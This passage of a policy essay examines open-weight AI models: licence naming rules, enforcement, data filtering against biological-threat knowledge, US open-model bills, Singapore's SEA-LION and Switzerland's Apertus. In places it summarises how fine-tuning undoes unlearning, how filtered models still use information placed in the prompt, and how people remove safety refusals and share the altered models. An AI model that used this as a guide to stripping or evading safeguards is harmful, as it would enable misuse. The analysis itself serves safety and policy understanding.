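The licence that Chae and colleagues drafted has a broader rule, similar to one in Meta's Llama licence. Anyone who uses a model or its outputs to improve another model, and then releases the result, must start the new model's name with the original model's name. Composer 2 would have been called something like "Kimi K2.5 Composer 2", so customers could have seen its origin without finding a leftover identifier. The rule would reveal more than Moonshot's clause does because it has no revenue threshold and covers distillation.

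Requiring a model's name to begin with the name of the model it was built from would work poorly for models built from several others, since only one name can come first. DeepSeek called one of its distilled models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which identifies both sources but doesn't begin with "Llama", the name of Meta's model. The draft also exempts companies that receive a model inside a finished product, so a bank that bought a finished assistant could still give it any name.

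Moonshot changed its approach with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The requirement applies once a company and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. These agreements could require hosts to show customers the model card or notify them of any compression of the model, but Moonshot's main purpose appears to be earning money from the hosts.

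### Who could enforce the terms?

Normally the developer would have to discover a breach of its licence and then enforce the licence itself. Comparing the two models' weights could support its claim, and Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a whole family tree of models this way. But the developer can make the comparison only if it can get the other company's weights. Suing a small firm in another country may also cost more than the developer could recover.

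Large hosts are easier to find. Willison reports that OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers when Moonshot released the weights. A large host also has money to lose and customers who expect it to follow the licence terms. But Moonshot has no obvious reason to sue anyone for passing on K3's political defaults, because they are Moonshot's own. A customer who gets a misleading answer has a reason to complain but isn't a party to the licence.

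Hosting sites have more practical power than either. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites ask users to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, give well-documented models more prominence and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Casper and colleagues caution that sites host so many models that they already struggle to identify those that break their rules. Checking which model an upload was built from might be more manageable. Hugging Face often hosts both models, so it could compare their weights and flag uploads that name the wrong original model or none.

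### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Licences work only if people obey them or someone enforces them, so researchers have also looked for safeguards that persist when users ignore the terms. Some have tried "unlearning", which aims to suppress dangerous knowledge in a trained model instead of teaching the model to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. This may be because the knowledge is still in the weights.

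In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning about biological threats by filtering related text out of its pretraining data. A program first flagged about 8% of the documents by searching for terms from a list. A small language model then read the flagged documents and separated ordinary biology from riskier material. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document.

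The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models with harmless questions, chosen because correct answers suggest related dangerous knowledge. They also removed questions that models could guess from the answer options alone, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original four-option test.

| Test | Result for the filtered models |
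|---|---|
| Answering without the options in view | About as good as guessing |
| Unrelated knowledge and common sense | No loss that the researchers could detect |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | The missing knowledge did not return |
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related science | Substantial resistance, more than ten times that of earlier post-training methods |
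| Questions with a passage containing the answer | Answered well |

The Wikipedia result matters to companies with no bad intentions because the same ordinary fine-tuning quickly undid one of the competing safeguards. The method's main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool could look up what the model never learned. The researchers found that an additional safeguard made the models worse at using such information, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt. They argue that the extra danger may be limited, since a person who can search for the information can also read it without the model.

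O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. They expect suitable training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and were not trained as chat assistants, and the study covered only one dangerous subject. Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, note that one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. gpt-oss was also the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

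### Could filtering remove a political default?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model learns from a few documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies. When other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, possibly because they had learned less about what to avoid.

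A political lean is probably closer to a general tendency, since a model can learn it from millions of ordinary documents. A keyword filter couldn't remove it without removing most writing about politics. Filtering also wouldn't prevent refusals that a developer adds later in post-training.

Filtering training data could, however, create an unwanted default that is unusually hard to correct. If a developer removed every document about the Tiananmen Square massacre before training, the model would learn nothing about the event. Perplexity could retrain R1 to answer such questions partly because R1 had already learned about many of the subjects it avoided. Had R1 been filtered this way, Perplexity would have had to teach it the history first. A deployer could still supply an article in the prompt, but only if it knew the information was missing. There is no evidence that a developer has done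 this deliberately, and removing a widely discussed event in every language would be difficult.

### Who removes a default, and who never notices it?

People often remove a model's refusals and share the result. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts these altered models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It lists 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts uploaded 52% of the compressed versions. Removing an original therefore does little to make it unavailable, because other people have already copied it. About 57% of the altered models came from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones.

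10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These figures measure supply better than harm. An AI model sorted the uploads on Hugging Face, many of which may contain nearly identical weights. The GitHub applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of roughly seven each, so most probably have few users.

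People put this much effort into removing safety refusals because those they obstruct notice them immediately. Someone who is refused help with fraud can look for a model without the refusal. A bank customer who reads a fluent answer that leaves out a massacre has no reason to look for another model, and the bank receives no complaint. A political default can therefore stay in the bank's product for years, even though the bank could afford to correct it. People may remove a safety refusal from some copies soon after release, even though nearly everyone wants it.

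Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its political bias. An altered copy of Qwen might answer a question about Xinjiang that the original declined, but still give the Chinese government's account or omit the main criticism. Someone who chose that copy because its name included "uncensored" could easily assume the answer was accurate because the model didn't refuse.

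## Would more domestic open models change whose defaults spread?

Airbnb uses Qwen because it is capable, cheap and easy to adapt. A warning label doesn't change any of that, but Airbnb might switch to a better American model. Several governments are therefore funding open models of their own or helping local companies build them. Any replacement for Qwen would bring its own developer's defaults.

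### What the House chairmen want to build

The House Homeland Security Committee puts "Build the American Alternative" first among its five groups of recommendations. The main proposal, which Uren calls "great", is a national open-weight initiative with four parts.

| Part | What developers would get | Possible effect on defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing power | Time on government-funded machines | Little by itself |
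| Shared evaluation | Common facilities for testing models | Testers could put the same political questions to every model |
| Lawful access to frontier models | Permission to train on the answers of leading American models | New models could learn the older models' refusals and opinions |
| Federal purchasing | A dependable early customer | Developers would have a reason to suit the government's preferences |

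The third part would create a legal form of distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so the plan would need their consent or a change in the law. Uren expects fierce lobbying against it. The chairmen also suggest a contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose prizes helped start the self-driving car industry.

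Legal distillation would make it cheaper to train a good open model, but it could also make the new models more alike. If five American companies trained on Claude's answers, their models would share many habits. Kimi may already have some of those habits, since US agencies say Moonshot trained it on answers from GPT-4o and Claude. The initiative could limit the problem by requiring developers to name the models they distilled from. Developers could also distil only mathematics and code, which would probably pass on few political refusals.

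### Closing the gap in price and quality

A company that processes 10 billion tokens a month would pay $5,000 for a Chinese model priced at $0.50 per million tokens. At the widest price gap the committees reported, it would pay 30 times as much, or $150,000, for an American one. Few managers would spend an extra $145,000 a month to avoid a refusal their customers might never see.

But an American open-weight model wouldn't have to cost that much. The comparison uses the prices companies charge for API access, and the developer of a closed model can set its own price. Any cloud company can host an open-weight model, so competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. That cost depends mainly on the model's size and design, so an American model built like Kimi would cost about as much to run as Kimi does. The government would therefore need someone to train and publish a model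 as good as the Chinese ones, but it wouldn't have to subsidise every answer.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, cites a reported training cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1. That figure leaves out much of a developer's spending, including staff, failed experiments and chips. But Grogan points out that DeepSeek published the methods that made its training efficient, so American developers can use them too.

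American developers have had less reason than Chinese ones to focus on open models, because a company with a leading closed model can earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away. At a House hearing before the open-source bill advanced, Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked how China had got ahead in open models. A witness, Mr Chilson, replied that Chinese developers had turned to them partly "because they had no alternative", since they couldn't match the best American closed models (House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness*). Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have all published weights, but Uren considers their models worse than the Chinese ones.

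Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from, so an American model as good as the best Chinese ones would spread around the world. This is probably right for new products, but existing products may switch more slowly. DoorDash, for example, said replacing one of its Chinese models could take six months. Brookings also says critics of Chinese models offer "little to no supporting evidence" of a security threat. The evidence of political restrictions is much stronger, but companies rarely choose a model on that basis.

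The US already funds one fully open effort. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, the Seattle nonprofit that develops the OLMo models. The CREATE AI Act would also establish a permanent national pool of computing power and data for researchers. A House committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill is the closest proposal in Congress to the public computing power the chairmen want, but a pool shared among many projects may not have enough capacity to train a rival to Kimi K3.

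### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August 2026. Its official purpose is to have the Commerce Department encourage people to use American open models (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). Five days later, a House subcommittee considered it alongside 11 other bills (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026). The subcommittee sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee.

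The bill would have the Commerce Department identify what stops people from using American open models, work with companies and startups, and develop policies to help. The summary of these duties in the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) mentions no money for training models. The bill is therefore much more modest than the chairmen's initiative and would do little to close a gap in quality.

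Its most useful provision for defaults is a public assessment of leading models from "foreign adversary" countries, covering accuracy and censorship as well as security. The department would also compare their cost, performance and adoption with those of American open models. But the summary requires a censorship assessment only for the foreign models. A company could learn from the published results that Qwen avoids questions about Xinjiang, but not how Llama handles questions about American politics. Testing both with the same questions would cost little more.

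Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses the bill of "blatant double standards" for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. Its complaint about one-sided testing is fair, although the newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and praises China's approach as open and inclusive without addressing the content rules that Chinese developers must follow.

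The bill also requires a qualified model to come from "U.S. persons", and it excludes models developed or made available by covered nations or entities they control. Llama clearly qualifies and Qwen clearly doesn't, but R1 1776 is harder to place because an American company retrained and published it after a Chinese company had done most of the training. If it counted as American, the government could end up promoting a model with some of DeepSeek's defaults, but excluding it would mean companies lose official support for one of the best-known corrections of those defaults.

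PolicySoup lists Evans's bill as still in committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both. None of the 11 other AI bills that the House Science Committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Evans's bill lapses, the new majority could revive it, but someone would have to reintroduce it.

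The administration is also promoting American AI abroad through export packages that combine chips, models and services. The owner of a model in a package must be at least 51% American-owned and controlled, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Calls AI Wizards to Export American Brainpower Globally*. The rules are more flexible for open-weight models and appear to let an American company qualify by deploying a model it doesn't own. If the programme succeeds, more people in other countries will use models with American defaults, and their governments will have the same reasons to test American models such as Llama that the US government has to test Chinese models such as Qwen.

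### Singapore adapts a Chinese model

Few countries can afford to compete with Alibaba or OpenAI, so many adapt an existing model. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 to serve Southeast Asian languages, but later built versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025, it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

AI Singapore trained that model further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba had used about 36 trillion tokens for the original, so this added about 0.3%. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training 32 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost less than $30,000 at $2 per H100 chip per hour. Collecting the text and paying researchers costs far more. In December 2023, Singapore announced S$70 million for its wider language-model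 programme, which covers several models and training for engineers.

The extra training seems to have improved the model's language ability. At release, the model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. An independent test would be more convincing, but a small country got a useful model for much less than it would cost to train one from scratch.

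Most of the model's knowledge still comes from Alibaba's training data, which outsiders can't inspect. SEA-HELM covers language tasks, local culture and toxic content, so a high score doesn't show whether the model kept Qwen's political restrictions. If a Vietnamese student asked who owns the Paracel Islands, which both China and Vietnam claim, the model could answer in excellent Vietnamese but give only China's case. AI Singapore could check by asking its Qwen and Gemma versions the same questions, then comparing each version's answers with those of the model it was built from.

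### Switzerland trains its own

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. The languages included Swiss German and Romansh, which has tens of thousands of speakers. Along with the weights, the team published its code, intermediate versions of the model, and the training data or the means to rebuild it.

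Training from scratch let the Swiss team decide what the model would learn. The team left out content from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, including copies made before the sites objected. This respects the sites' owners but may leave gaps in the model's knowledge. Many newspapers have opted out, for example, so Apertus may have learned about some events from less careful sources.

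The team also wrote a public charter based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, and used it to train the model's answers on contested subjects. A Swiss citizen who thinks an answer is slanted can read the charter and dispute its contents, whereas people outside Alibaba can't read the instructions that shaped Qwen.

Even so, Apertus isn't wholly Swiss. Its tokenizer is adapted from one by the French company Mistral. The team used other developers' models, including Qwen, to help produce and grade post-training examples. Much of the pretraining text came from the same public web that American and Chinese companies use. A country that wanted to remove every foreign influence would have to write and grade its own examples, and would still have too little local text to train a large model.

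| | SEA-LION built on Qwen3-32B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training by the local team | Over 100 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Estimated cost of computing | Under $30,000 | About $9 million |
| Language | Better in Southeast Asian languages | Broad coverage, including Romansh |
| Knowledge | Mostly from Alibaba's training | From data the Swiss team selected |
| Values | Qwen's political defaults may remain | A public charter, with some influence from other developers' models |
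| Open to inspection | Weights, but not Alibaba's data | Weights, code, training data and intermediate versions |

The same rule of thumb gives an estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training Apertus (6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens), which would cost about $9 million at the same hourly rate. As with SEA-LION, this estimate leaves out staff, data preparation and failed runs.

Kimi K2.5 took about as much computing as Apertus but is far more capable. Apertus's developers compared their model with Llama models from 2024. Part of the difference comes from Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design, which lets K2.5 hold far more weights than it uses for each token, whereas Apertus uses all 70 billion. Moonshot also put much more effort into training K2.5 to write code and work as an agent. Public computing power alone is therefore unlikely to produce an American rival to Kimi. The initiative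 would also need people who can design and post-train a leading model, and many of them can earn more at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Tracing a default to its source

James Landay of Stanford HAI supports the strictest level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades models by how much their developers release. He argues that researchers can't study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions if they don't have the data.

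Suppose Apertus told a user that Taiwan was a province of China. Researchers could ask the same question of versions saved at different stages of training. If the answer appeared only after post-training, they could search the post-training examples for Taiwan, remove the likely cause and repeat post-training. If the base model already gave the answer, they would search the pretraining text instead. They might find thousands of copies of a standard country list, or a large amount of state media. With Qwen, outsiders can sometimes compare a base model with its instruct version, but they can't search the training data for either.

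The Allen Institute made part of this easier in April 2025 by releasing OLMoTrace, which takes an OLMo model's answer and finds matching passages in the training data within seconds. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same idea from many differently worded documents. The surest test is to retrain the model without the suspect text, which is affordable for post-training but could cost millions of dollars for pretraining.

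The open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies compares open-weight models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and runs some US military systems, according to Microsoft (2026). Programmers can usually trace a fault in open-source software to particular lines of code. They can't trace a model's fault to its source with the weights alone, so the comparison fits Apertus much better than Llama.

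Landay also argues that with a truly open system "it doesn't matter as much whose flag is on the release", because anyone can inspect and adapt it. He wants universities to build such models, and he has an interest in their doing so because he directs a university institute. Apertus suggests that universities can build them, though not yet at the level of the best Chinese models.

Openness helps people find a default but doesn't remove it. Ceron and colleagues could measure the left-leaning documents in OLMo 3's training data because the Allen Institute had published the data, but OLMo 3 was trained on those documents anyway. Someone still has to search the data, decide whether the lean is a problem and train a corrected version, which companies then have to install.

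### One base, the same mistakes

Landay warns that if "open" only means downloadable, people will have exchanged one set of closed labs for another under a "different flag". A successful national model could make this worse, because if most American hospitals, schools and banks built on it, a mistake in it would reach all of them. A patient who doubted a hospital chatbot's answer and checked it with her insurer's chatbot could get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

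Using several base models would reduce this risk, but perhaps by less than people expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different developers. Models can also share political leanings, as Aldahoul and colleagues found with models from three countries.

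To get real variety, an initiative would therefore have to fund different training data and different groups of raters, not just different companies. It could also require at least one of its models to be trained without distillation. Each choice would make the models more expensive or less capable, and the companies using them might still all choose the best one. AI Singapore's practice of offering versions built on several base models is cheaper. If a test finds a problem in the Qwen version, a customer can move to the Gemma version without losing all the regional training.

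Supporters of domestic models reply that a local developer is at least accountable under local law. An American court can order an American company to hand over documents, and regulators can fine it for deceiving customers. Both would be much harder to do to a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. The argument is strong when a model writes insecure code or its developer lies about its safety. It is weaker for political slant in the US, where the First Amendment would probably protect the developer. Local law can also cause political slant, as China's content rules do.

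Public money gives governments another way to influence what a model says. A developer that depended on federal computing power and customers might train its model to avoid answers that would annoy the administration, even if nobody asked it to. Swiss officials could put similar pressure on the universities behind Apertus, but outsiders could look for the effects in Apertus's charter and training data. An American programme could offer similar protection by funding only developers that publish their post-training data and instructions to raters.

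Grogan argues that a government holding a model's weights controls the model "on its own terms". This is true whether the weights came from Alibaba or an American university. The government still has to test the model, on questions about China if it runs Qwen and about the US if it runs an American model.
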